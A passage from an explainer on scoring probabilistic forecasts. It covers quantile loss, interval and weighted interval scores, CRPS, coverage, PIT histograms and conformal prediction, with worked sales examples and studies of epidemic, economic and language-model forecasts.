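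The statistician had the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 compared with 0.97. The statistician reported the mean, which was too high for this score because the median of this skewed distribution is only 0.455 times the mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median scored 0.86. The statistician's mean percentage error was about 18 times the pessimist's, and a forecaster who reported one ten-billionth every day beat them both. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome reversed this bias toward low forecasts, and the optimist then beat both the statistician and the pessimist.

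Percentage error is nevertheless common in business. Gneiting summarizes three surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it. He recommends either telling forecasters in advance which score will apply or asking them for a specific feature of their distribution, such as the mean or the median. To compare errors in proportion to the outcome, an evaluator can use the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. The median is again the best report under this score.

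An evaluator who has the full predictive distribution can score its mean by squared error and its median by absolute error. But according to R-universe's *Prediction scores*, a guide to scoring statistical models, applied papers often use the mean for both, partly because the median can be harder to compute. Comparing absolute errors then penalizes a model with a skewed distribution even if that distribution is exactly right.

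### Forecasts with the same median

Suppose a rival also centres his forecast on $500,000 but gives a standard deviation of $10,000 instead of the owner's $100,000. His central 90% interval runs from $484,000 to $516,000, and hers runs from $336,000 to $664,000. Their median errors are identical whatever that month's sales are. The two forecasts imply very different probabilities that the shop will miss a loan payment, but a bank could not use median error to choose between them.

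Median error is a proper score because forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misreporting the median. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that scores that depend on only one summary of the distribution are typically not strictly proper. A forecaster scored only on median error has no incentive to report uncertainty honestly, or even to estimate it.

### Quantile loss

An evaluator can check the width of a forecast by scoring other quantiles besides the median. Absolute error charges the same rate for overshooting and undershooting, which is why its best report has equal probability on each side. Charging different rates moves the best report to another quantile. For a stated quantile q at level τ, the quantile loss is

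τ·(y − q) if the outcome y is above q
(1 − τ)·(q − y) if the outcome is below q

The owner's 95% quantile is $664,000. If sales come to $700,000, her quantile loss is 0.95 × $36,000 = $34,200. If they come to $600,000, it is 0.05 × $64,000 = $3,200. Each dollar that sales land above the quantile adds 19 times as much loss as each dollar they land below it. At the 50% level both multipliers are one half, so the median's absolute error is twice its quantile loss.

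Raising q by a small amount d changes the expected loss by d·(1 − τ)·F(q) − d·τ·(1 − F(q)), which simplifies to d·(F(q) − τ). The expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, so forecasters do best by reporting the τ-quantile they actually believe.

Quantile loss can also represent a financial cost. Suppose the owner loses 19 cents of profit for every dollar of demand she can't meet, and 1 cent for every dollar of stock she fails to sell. Her cost is 0.20 times the quantile loss at the 95% level, so she should stock up to her 95% quantile. Stocking only to the median would be a poor choice, because she would run out in half of all months.

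### The interval score

A central interval consists of two quantiles, so an evaluator can score it by adding their quantile losses. For a central interval from l to u with probability 1 − α, multiplying the sum by 2/α gives the interval score:

(u − l) + (2/α)·(distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the penalty is $20 for each dollar by which sales fall outside the interval. The owner's interval is $328,000 wide, so she scores $328,000 if sales fall anywhere inside it. If sales are $700,000, they are $36,000 outside the interval and she scores $328,000 + 20 × $36,000 = $1,048,000. Her overconfident rival scores $32,000 when sales are $510,000, but $1,712,000 when they are $600,000.

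The penalty rate of 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval, gives the owner her best expected score when she reports the interval she actually believes. If she raises the upper end by $1, the extra width always adds $1 to her score, but the penalty falls by $20 whenever sales land above the interval. These effects balance on average when the chance of sales above the upper end is 1 in 20, or 5%, which is where a central 90% interval should end.

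Gneiting and Raftery trace the score back at least to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. They also used a simulation to show why an evaluator needs to combine interval width and misses in one score. They generated 100,000 steps of a series whose uncertainty varied with its last value, and compared three ways of constructing 95% intervals. The intervals from all three methods contained close to 95% of the outcomes.

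| Method | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution given the last value | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| Long-run distribution, the same at every step | 5.45 | 7.9 |
| Intervals designed for the smallest average width | 3.79 | 5.2 |

An analyst who picked the narrowest intervals with the right hit rate would choose the third method. Its intervals are narrow on average because they shrink to a single point when the uncertainty is greatest. Misses at those steps are large, and the interval score penalizes larger misses more, so the true distribution gets a better score.

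### The weighted interval score

One interval still leaves most of the distribution unscored. An outcome at the centre of the interval receives the same score as one just inside the edge. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked each team for a median and 11 central intervals, or 23 quantiles in all. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine them in a weighted interval score (WIS). For K intervals and a median m, it is

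WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2)·ISₖ] / (K + ½)

where ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor of 2/αₖ in the interval score, so the WIS is simply the average of twice the quantile loss over all the quantiles. The table works this out for the owner's five quantiles when sales are $700,000.

| Quantile | Value | Distance from sales | Twice the quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
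| 5% | $336,000 | $364,000 | $36,400 |
| 25% | $433,000 | $267,000 | $133,500 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 75% | $567,000 | $133,000 | $199,500 |
| 95% | $664,000 | $36,000 | $68,400 |
| **Average** | | | **$127,600** |

If a team submits only a median, the WIS is the absolute error. Some evaluators don't double the quantile losses as the WIS does. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged the plain quantile losses at 99 percentiles, so its scores are half the corresponding WIS.

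The WIS also splits into the average width of the intervals, penalties for outcomes above them and penalties for outcomes below them, so an analyst can see why one model beat another. Bracher and colleagues compared two models from FluSight, a US flu forecasting challenge, on one-week-ahead forecasts for the 2016/17 season. The models' average WIS values were 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points. Their intervals were similarly wide, so nearly all of the gap came from outcomes that fell outside the weaker model's intervals.

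### The continuous ranked probability score

As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, the WIS approaches the CRPS, which is twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. The CRPS is proper because the honest quantile minimizes the expected loss at each level, so the honest distribution minimizes the average. It is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, because any other distribution must have some wrong quantiles.

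Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, list two other formulas that give the same number. One adds up Brier scores. For any threshold, the forecast implies a probability that the outcome will be at or below it, and the outcome then either is or isn't. The CRPS is the Brier score of that probability, integrated over all thresholds. The other formula uses distances:

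CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. On its own it would be an improper score, because a forecaster could minimize it by putting all her probability on her median. The second term corrects this by giving credit for spread.

Take the owner's bell curve and sales of $600,000. The average distance between a random draw from her forecast and $600,000 is $116,700. Two random draws are $112,800 apart on average, and half of that is $56,400. Her CRPS is $116,700 − $56,400 = $60,200, after rounding. For any normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

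CRPS = σ·[z·(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. If sales hit her median exactly, her median error is zero but her CRPS is $23,400, because her forecast was wide. If they come to $700,000, her median error is $200,000 and her CRPS is $145,300, because she had warned that sales might be far from the median.

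If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so an evaluator can compare point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts directly. Suppose sales follow a bell curve around $500,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000. The table compares forecasters who all give the correct centre but different widths.

| Stated standard deviation | Expected median error | Expected CRPS |
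|---|---|---|
| $0 (a point forecast) | $79,800 | $79,800 |
| $10,000 | $79,800 | $74,500 |
| $50,000 | $79,800 | $61,000 |
| $100,000 | $79,800 | $56,400 |
| $200,000 | $79,800 | $65,600 |

Median error is the same in every row, while the CRPS is lowest for the true width. The CRPS also penalizes overconfidence less heavily than the NLL does. Stating half the true width raises the NLL by about two and a half times as much as stating double the true width, but it raises the CRPS by only half as much ($4,600 compared with $9,200).

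The distance formula also works directly on samples. The owner's five samples were $431,000, $478,000, $512,000, $546,000 and $655,000. For a sale price of $600,000, their average distance from the outcome is $97,600. The average distance between two samples is $82,600 if the analyst counts all 25 ordered pairs, including each sample paired with itself, which gives a CRPS of $56,300. This is the exact score of a forecast that consists of only those five values. If the samples stand for a smooth distribution, the analyst should leave out the self-pairs, as Waghmare and Ziegel do. The average distance between samples then rises to $103,200 and the CRPS falls to $46,000. Leaving out the self-pairs gives the right score on average over repeated sampling, but here, with only five samples, the result is further from the bell curve's true score of $60,200. Neither calculation needs a bandwidth or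 an assumption about the tails.

### Credit for probability near the outcome

Unlike the NLL, the CRPS takes into account how close the rest of the probability was to the outcome. Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance to sales of exactly $600,000, which turns out to be the outcome. The CRPS is $40,500 for the forecaster who put the other 90% on $550,000, and $324,000 for the one who put it on $200,000.

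FluSight's organizers wanted to give credit for near misses. Until the 2018/19 season, they scored each forecast by adding up the probability in the bins around the outcome and taking the logarithm of the total. That score is improper. The WIS and the CRPS also give credit for near misses, but they are proper.

Bracher and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with two forecasts of hospital beds needed on a given day, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the hospital turns out to need 190 beds, the lower forecast has a slightly better NLL, 9.37 nats compared with 9.69, because its wider distribution gives more probability to 190. The higher forecast has the better WIS, 87.8 beds compared with 103.9. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the higher forecast and 118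 under the lower one. Neither would have been enough, but 128 is closer, and for a planner that seems a better reason to prefer a forecast than the probability it gave to 190.

When an outcome is far from the forecast, the CRPS grows only in proportion to the error, unlike the NLL, a contrast Gneiting also draws. In the earlier comparison of forecasters with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, a single outcome 10 units from the centre decided the ranking by NLL. Under the CRPS, that outcome adds only 0.28 units more to the narrow forecaster's total than to the wide one's. If the other 99 outcomes follow the narrow forecaster's bell curve, her total on those should be lower by about 2.8 units, so she would probably win.

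Whether this leniency is desirable depends on the consequences of mistakes. Bracher and colleagues prefer the WIS or the CRPS for hard-to-predict situations such as the pandemic, where outcomes often fall far out in the tails and a single such outcome could dominate the average NLL. They accept that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate if one badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences. Like the Brier score, the CRPS barely distinguishes a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

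Allen and colleagues warn that scoring only the cases in which an extreme outcome occurred makes a proper score improper, since forecasters would gain by always exaggerating the chance of an extreme. An evaluator who cares mainly about extremes can more safely give some thresholds more weight in the CRPS, whatever the outcome. For example, a supplier who cares only about sales above $500,000 can raise every lower sample to $500,000, do the same to the outcome if it is lower, and then compute the CRPS as usual. The owner's two lowest samples both become $500,000, and with sales of $600,000 her score falls from $56,300 to $50,900. The supplier applies the same rule in months with low sales, which penalizes forecasters who exaggerate the chance of high sales.

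## Percentile-interval coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. If the shop owner issues a central 90% interval every month for five years and sales fall inside it in 51 of the 60 months, her coverage is 85%, below the target of 90%. Coverage below the target means that the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, and coverage above it means that they are too wide.

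A single quantile also has a coverage, which is the share of outcomes at or below it. For the 95% quantile, this share should be 95%. The coverage of a central 90% interval is the coverage of its 95% quantile minus that of its 5% quantile, unless rounded outcomes land exactly on an end of the interval. Errors in the same direction therefore cancel. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on $500,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000, so that the central 90% interval runs from $336,000 to $664,000. An interval from $267,000 to $634,000 also contains 90% of outcomes, because 1% fall below it and 9% above. An owner who stocks up to the top of that interval will run out in 9% of months rather than the 5% she expects.

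For this reason, *t₀* (2026), which introduces a model for forecasting time series, reports the coverage of each quantile as well as of the ranges between them. The range from the model's 10% quantile to its 90% quantile was slightly too narrow, containing 78.4% of outcomes instead of 80%. The 80% intervals of another time series model, described in *Morpheus-2.0* (2026), contained only 49.3% of outcomes. Too many outcomes fell below each of its low quantiles and too few fell below each of its high ones, as happens when a forecast is too narrow. If the forecast had been too high or too low, the coverage errors would have had the same sign at every level. Pooling several of the model's distributions raised the coverage of the 80% intervals to 75.7%.

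### The probability integral transform

An analyst can check every level at once with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. Under the owner's bell curve, sales of $600,000 have a PIT of 0.84 and sales of $400,000 a PIT of 0.16. Sales fall inside her central 90% interval exactly when the PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95, and any other interval corresponds to its own range of PIT values.

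If a forecast is calibrated, its PIT is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a continuous outcome Y with cumulative curve F, and any probability p,

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ the p-quantile) = p

This holds regardless of the forecast's centre, width or shape, so an analyst can pool the PIT values of very different forecasts in one histogram. The bars should be about equally high.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated 100,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and drew PIT histograms for several wrong forecasts. The table gives the expected shares of PIT values for three of these forecasts and for the correct one.

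| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Shape | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat | 90% |
| Standard deviation of 0.75 | 17% | 15% | 17% | U | 78% |
| Standard deviation of 2 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump | 99.9% |
| Mean of 0.5 | 22% | 18% | 4% | Slope | 86% |

If a forecast is too narrow, too many outcomes fall in its tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If it is too wide, too many fall near its centre and the histogram has a hump in the middle. The forecast with a mean of 0.5 is too high, so outcomes tend to fall in its lower part and the bars get shorter from left to right. When a forecast is too low, they get taller.

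A U shape can also come from forecasts of the right width. Suppose a forecaster's centre is half a standard deviation too high in summer and half a standard deviation too low in winter. Averaging the two seasons' histograms gives 13% of PIT values below 0.1, 13% above 0.9 and only 18% from 0.4 to 0.6. Widening the forecasts would flatten the combined histogram, but removing the seasonal bias would be better. Separate histograms for summer and winter would reveal the bias because they would slope in opposite directions.

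When a forecast's cumulative curve has a step at the outcome, the analyst draws the PIT at random from the range the step spans. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of no rain and the day stays dry, that range is 0 to 0.3. For forecasts given as samples, the analyst instead uses the outcome's rank among the samples. Sales of $600,000 exceed four of the owner's five samples, so they rank fifth out of six. Over many months, each of the six ranks should be equally common.

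### How many outcomes a coverage estimate needs

If n forecasts are independent and each interval has a probability p of containing its outcome, the observed coverage has a standard error of

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

For a 90% interval, this is 3 percentage points with 100 forecasts and 6.7 with 20. Reducing it to 1 point takes 900 forecasts.

With only 20 forecasts, observed coverage distinguishes poorly between good and bad intervals. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are correctly calibrated, there is still a 13% chance that they contain 80% or fewer of the outcomes. If they have a true coverage of only 80%, there is a 21% chance that they contain 90% or more. Higher levels need more data because misses are rarer. In 100 forecasts, correct 99% intervals have a 37% chance of no misses, and intervals that miss twice as often have a 13% chance. PIT histograms are similarly uncertain. When 100 values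 from a calibrated forecast are sorted into ten equal bins, each bin's count has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so unevenness of that size is not evidence of a bad forecast.

These figures assume independent outcomes. Suppose someone forecasts next week's flu admissions in 50 states. An unexpected wave would push admissions above the intervals in many states at once. If every pair of hits has a correlation of ρ, the n forecasts are worth only

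n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 50 states are worth 4.6 independent forecasts, and the standard error of a 90% interval's coverage is 14 points instead of 4. Adding more regions doesn't help much, since the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. More weeks would help. An analyst can compute the coverage of each week separately and base the standard error on how much it varies between weeks, although successive weeks are often related as well.

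Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, describe the extreme case of dependence between intervals. A quantity is proportional to an input, and a perfectly calibrated method gives a 95% interval for the unknown slope. Multiplying that interval by each input gives an interval for the height of the line at that input. If the slope's interval contains the true slope, all of these intervals contain the true line, and otherwise none of them do. Coverage in any one dataset is therefore either 100% or 0%, even though the method is right in 95% of datasets. In practice the dependence is usually weaker, partly because individual outcomes also contain their own noise.

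### Why coverage is not a proper score

If an evaluator prefers higher coverage, a forecaster does best by always giving the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity, which contains every outcome. If the evaluator prefers coverage close to 90%, she can give that same interval for nine forecasts out of ten and an empty interval for the tenth. Her coverage is then exactly 90%, even though her intervals provide no information about the outcomes.

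A forecaster can also bring low coverage up to 90% by issuing intervals with no bounds, which contain every outcome. If her first 50 intervals contained 40 outcomes, 50 unbounded ones would bring the total to 90 out of 100. If she instead kept reporting her real 90% intervals, she should expect to finish with 85.

A forecaster who knows nothing specific about each case can still achieve correct coverage by always reporting the long-run distribution, as the climatological forecaster did in the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery. Her PIT histogram would also be flat, so checking coverage at all levels instead of one wouldn't reveal her lack of knowledge.

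The interval score is a proper scoring rule that avoids these problems by penalizing wide intervals as well as misses. Coverage still shows whether a forecaster with a poor score is overconfident.

### Average and conditional coverage

Average coverage can be right even when coverage is wrong for every kind of case. Suppose the standard deviation of the owner's sales is $50,000 in half of the months and $150,000 in the other half, when tourists are in town. She knows the correct centre but always reports an interval that extends $192,000 on either side. It contains sales in practically 100% of the quiet months and 80% of the tourist months, so its average coverage is 90%. Intervals with 90% coverage in both kinds of month would extend $82,000 on either side in quiet months and $247,000 in tourist months. They would be narrower on average, and she could see from their widths which months are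 riskier.

Conditional coverage is coverage among cases that share a feature known in advance, such as the season. Sluijterman and colleagues tested how well average coverage reflects it. They generated data from a known curve and added noise that was much larger for some inputs than for others. They then used two neural-network methods to produce 90% intervals. The bootstrap method trained 50 networks on random resamples of the data and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The dropout method trained one network and made 100 predictions for each input, switching off random parts of the network each time. Both methods wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large for all inputs.

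The researchers repeated this 100 times. Average coverage was 86% for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout, so an evaluator who looked only at this number would have chosen the bootstrap. But because the researchers knew the true curve and noise, they could also compute the coverage at each input over all 100 repetitions. They squared its distance from 90% and averaged over the inputs, which gave 0.011 for the bootstrap and 0.005 for dropout. This measure is the sum of two parts:

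(average coverage − 0.9)² + variance of coverage across inputs

For the bootstrap, the first part is only 0.0016, so its coverage must have varied by roughly 10 points between inputs. Its intervals were much too wide for some inputs and much too narrow for others. For dropout, the first part is nearly the whole total, and the intervals were a little too narrow almost everywhere.

A test modelled on real house prices in Boston gave worse results. Average coverage of the 80% intervals was close to 80% in most repetitions, but the intervals for nearly every individual house were too wide or too narrow. Coverage for a single house was typically off by 17 or 18 percentage points under both methods.

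In another experiment, the ranking by average coverage was misleading in the opposite direction. Training data were scarce in the middle of the input range, and both methods gave 80% intervals for new observations and for the true curve. Dropout's intervals covered 83% of new observations, closer to the 80% target than the bootstrap's 87%. But where data were scarce, dropout's intervals for the curve became narrower, while the bootstrap's became wider, as they should. Coverage of new observations didn't reveal this difference because the noise in the observations was large enough to hide it.

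With real data, nobody knows the true coverage at each input, so analysts can only group similar cases and compute each group's coverage. For forecasts over time, *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) computes coverage in a moving window of 100 periods and takes the root mean square of its distance from the target. This measure detects methods that alternate between intervals that are too wide and too narrow, but it isn't zero even for a perfect method. With independent outcomes, the coverage of a 90% interval in a window of 100 has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points by chance, so only a value well above 3 points indicates a problem. Similarly, if an analyst tests 20 groups, about one will differ from the target by more than two standard errors even if every interval has the right coverage.

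### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction adjusts a forecaster's intervals according to past errors so that their coverage reaches a chosen level. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, set out a common version. The analyst takes n past cases that played no part in fitting the model and measures how far each outcome lay outside its interval. For an outcome inside the interval, she records the distance to the nearer end with a minus sign. She then sorts the n distances and picks the k-th smallest, where

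k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

and 1 − α is the desired coverage. Finally, she moves both ends of each new interval outwards by that distance, or inwards if it is negative.

Suppose the owner wants 90% intervals and has 99 past months, so k is 90. If the 90th smallest distance is $40,000, she widens each interval by $40,000 at each end. The guarantee requires the new month to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning any order of the 100 months would have been equally likely. The new month's distance is then equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case sales fall inside the widened interval. The argument works for any distribution of sales, however bad the original intervals were.

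The "n + 1" matters in small samples. With 10 past cases, an analyst who takes the 90% quantile of the distances gets the ninth smallest, and the probability that a new distance is no larger is 9/11, or 82%. The formula gives the tenth smallest, which raises the probability to 10/11, or 91%. With fewer than 9 past cases for a 90% interval, or fewer than 99 for a 99% interval, k is larger than n and the only interval with guaranteed coverage is infinitely wide. *A level is not a rank* (2026) audited how ten published software libraries convert the desired level into a rank. It tested forecasts of 250 monthly series, and some settings led to infinite intervals for every series.

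The guarantee applies to average coverage over all cases, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of case. The owner's interval of $192,000 on either side would satisfy it, even though its coverage in tourist months is only 80%. The guarantee also averages over the past data that the analyst might have drawn. With 99 past cases, the true coverage after the adjustment has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%, so an unlucky analyst can end up with 85%. If the original forecasts are poor, the adjusted intervals must be very wide to reach the right coverage, which makes them less useful.

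Exchangeability is often the assumption most likely to fail in forecasting. If a new competitor opens next door, the owner's past errors no longer indicate how large her next ones will be. Online versions of conformal prediction adjust the intervals as outcomes arrive, aiming for the right coverage on average over the long run. Coverage alone doesn't make the intervals useful, since nine infinitely wide intervals followed by an empty one would meet a 90% target. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applies an online version to weather forecasts and improves calibration without worsening the CRPS.

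### Coverage of epidemic and economic forecasts

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) measured coverage in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, before the outcomes were known. The evaluation covered 28 models, 50 states and 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. All 28 models had less than 95% coverage for their 95% intervals, and half had less than 80%. The table shows five of the 28 models.

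| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of all eligible models | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% |
| Baseline (last week's deaths as the median) | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% |

Only the ensemble's coverage came within five percentage points of the target at both the 50% and 95% levels. DeepGLEAM's 95% intervals were slightly too narrow and its 50% intervals were far too wide, so its distributions had the wrong shape as well as the wrong width. Checking coverage at only one level would have missed this. Reasonable coverage also did not ensure accuracy. The 95% and 50% intervals of epiforecasts-ensemble1 contained 87% and 46% of outcomes, close to the baseline's coverage, but its weighted interval score was more than three times as high as the baseline's.

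The ensemble's coverage also varied widely between waves of the pandemic. Its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, and 95% or more in others, such as those in Louisiana and Michigan, where the intervals were very wide. Forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. The ensemble's figures come from 14,260 forecasts, which would imply a tiny standard error if the forecasts were independent. But Cramer and colleagues warn that errors were correlated across states, weeks and horizons, which makes rigorous comparisons between models difficult.

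Psychologists call excessive certainty about one's own estimates overprecision. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Experience does not eliminate overprecision. The Irish Times (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 forecasts made by professional economists since 1968, which found that they had 53% confidence in their forecasts but were correct 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time.

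Economists' overconfidence seems to depend on how far ahead they forecast. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) divides the squared error of each forecast of US growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 by the variance the forecaster stated. The ratio should average 1. It averaged between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead, but below 1 for forecasts less than a year ahead, where the economists were, if anything, too cautious. If the errors were normally distributed, a ratio of 2 would reduce the coverage of a 90% interval to 76%, and a ratio of 4 would reduce it to 59%. These conversions are rough, because a few huge errors can raise the average ratio without putting many outcomes outside the interval. The ratios are also uncertain, and for inflation, a ratio of 1 was within the margin of error at every horizon.

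### Intervals from language models

Language models can state intervals in words when asked, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 those intervals were much too narrow. Epstein and colleagues built a benchmark called FermiEval from a school science competition, with questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten. On 500 test questions, the 99% intervals of three small models contained the answer 65% of the time on average.

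The models' coverage barely changed with the confidence level that the researchers requested. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals had 63% coverage, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a language model behaves as if it had access to only a slice of its own distribution, so its intervals leave out the tails at every level. The probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer contained some of the missing information. When the researchers built intervals from those probabilities instead of asking for an interval in words, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90%.

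Larger models also did poorly on harder questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on estimating 400 statistics about health, personality, salaries and jobs, such as the share of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%, while more reasoning did not consistently improve coverage. The wording may explain part of the shortfall, because some prompts asked for a "95% confidence interval". A model could take that to mean the sampling error of a survey, which is usually much smaller than the model's own uncertainty about the answer.

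Conformal prediction corrected the average coverage in both studies. On FermiEval, it brought the 99% intervals to 99% coverage and reduced their interval score by 54%, because the penalties for the misses it prevented were larger than the penalty for the extra width. Hobor and colleagues reached about 95% coverage in most of their groups, but they based each adjustment on few past cases. They used 30% of the answers in each group, which is 30 if a model answered all 100 questions. With 30 past cases, the formula for a 95% interval picks the largest distance, so a single bad answer determines the width of all the new intervals.

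Unlike the two studies above, *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested forecasts of the future. It used 1,000 questions from news articles, about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Eleven models could search an archive of older news before giving a 90% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is between 1 and 2 points, so all eleven models were clearly overconfident, but Grok 4's lead over GPT-5.4 could be chance. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so later models may come closer to 90%.

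When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for an interval without specifying 90%, its coverage fell to 68.2%. Coverage also fell as the true value increased, from above 80% for most models for values between 1 and 10 to below 65% for most for values above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle with very large quantities. This is plausible, but they grouped the questions by the true value, which no forecaster knows in advance. Even a calibrated forecaster has lower coverage among unusually large true values, because those are more likely to lie above her intervals. Grouping the questions by the forecast median would avoid this problem.

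## When the scores disagree

This example reuses the simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery and adds an overconfident forecaster. The outcome is the sum of two independent random numbers, X and Z, each from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Forecasters can look up only X in advance. The ideal forecaster reports a bell curve centred on X with a variance of 1. The uninformed forecaster (called "climatological" in the simulation) reports the long-run distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The overconfident forecaster also centres her bell curve on X but states a variance of 0.25, so her standard deviation is half what it should be. The table gives the long-run averages for all three.

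| Forecaster | Median error | Coverage of 90% intervals | NLL, in nats | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.798 | 90% | 1.419 | 0.564 |
| Uninformed | 1.128 | 90% | 1.766 | 0.798 |
| Overconfident | 0.798 | 59% | 2.226 | 0.610 |

The ideal forecaster is first or tied for first on every measure, but the order of the other two varies. The overconfident forecaster ties with the ideal one on median error because both report X as their median, so their error is |Z|. The uninformed forecaster's error is |X + Z|, which is 1.41 times as large on average. The uninformed forecaster still ties with the ideal one on coverage, because his intervals are the right width for someone who doesn't know X. The overconfident forecaster's 90% intervals extend only 0.82 on either side of X instead of 1.64, so they miss 41% of outcomes.

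The NLL and the CRPS penalize both faults, but in different proportions. Not knowing X adds 0.347 nats to the NLL and 0.234 to the CRPS. Halving the standard deviation adds 0.807 nats to the NLL but only 0.046 to the CRPS. To show where the difference comes from, the next table gives each forecaster's score for several sizes of Z, averaged over X.

| Size of Z | NLL, overconfident | NLL, uninformed | CRPS, overconfident | CRPS, uninformed |
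|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 1.52 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 8.23 | 2.52 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 18.23 | 3.77 | 2.72 | 2.26 |

The overconfident forecaster does better on both scores when Z is close to 0. When Z is 2, she is 5.7 nats behind on the NLL, more than four times her lead when Z is 0. On the CRPS she is only 0.30 behind, less than her lead of 0.47 when Z is 0. Z is 2 or more in absolute value in about 5% of cases, which is often enough to decide who has the better average NLL but not who has the better average CRPS.

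The two scores would agree if she were less overconfident. With a stated standard deviation above about 0.61, she would beat the uninformed forecaster on the NLL too. Her CRPS is never worse than his, however narrow her forecast. If she put all her probability on X, her NLL would be infinite, but her CRPS would be 0.798, the same as his.

### Too wide against too narrow

Du compares two normal forecasts with the correct centre, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. The NLL ranks the wide forecast first for every factor, and the CRPS ranks the narrow one first. Two other strictly proper scores also rank the forecasts differently from each other. The quadratic score, which extends the Brier score to densities, ranks the wide forecast first. The spherical score, which divides the density at the outcome by a measure of the density's overall concentration, rates the two forecasts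 equally.

The result for the CRPS follows from a formula in Machete. A forecast's expected CRPS exceeds the perfect forecaster's by the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the true one, added up over all values. Let G be the true cumulative curve, with its centre at zero. A forecast that is k times too wide has the curve G(x/k), and one that is k times too narrow has the curve G(kx). Substituting kx for x in the first integral gives

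∫ (G(x/k) − G(x))² dx = k · ∫ (G(kx) − G(x))² dx

 

The gaps between the forecast and true cumulative distribution curves are equally high whether the forecast is k times too wide or k times too narrow, but they extend over k times the range when it is too wide. Stating double the true width therefore adds exactly twice as much to the expected CRPS as stating half of it.

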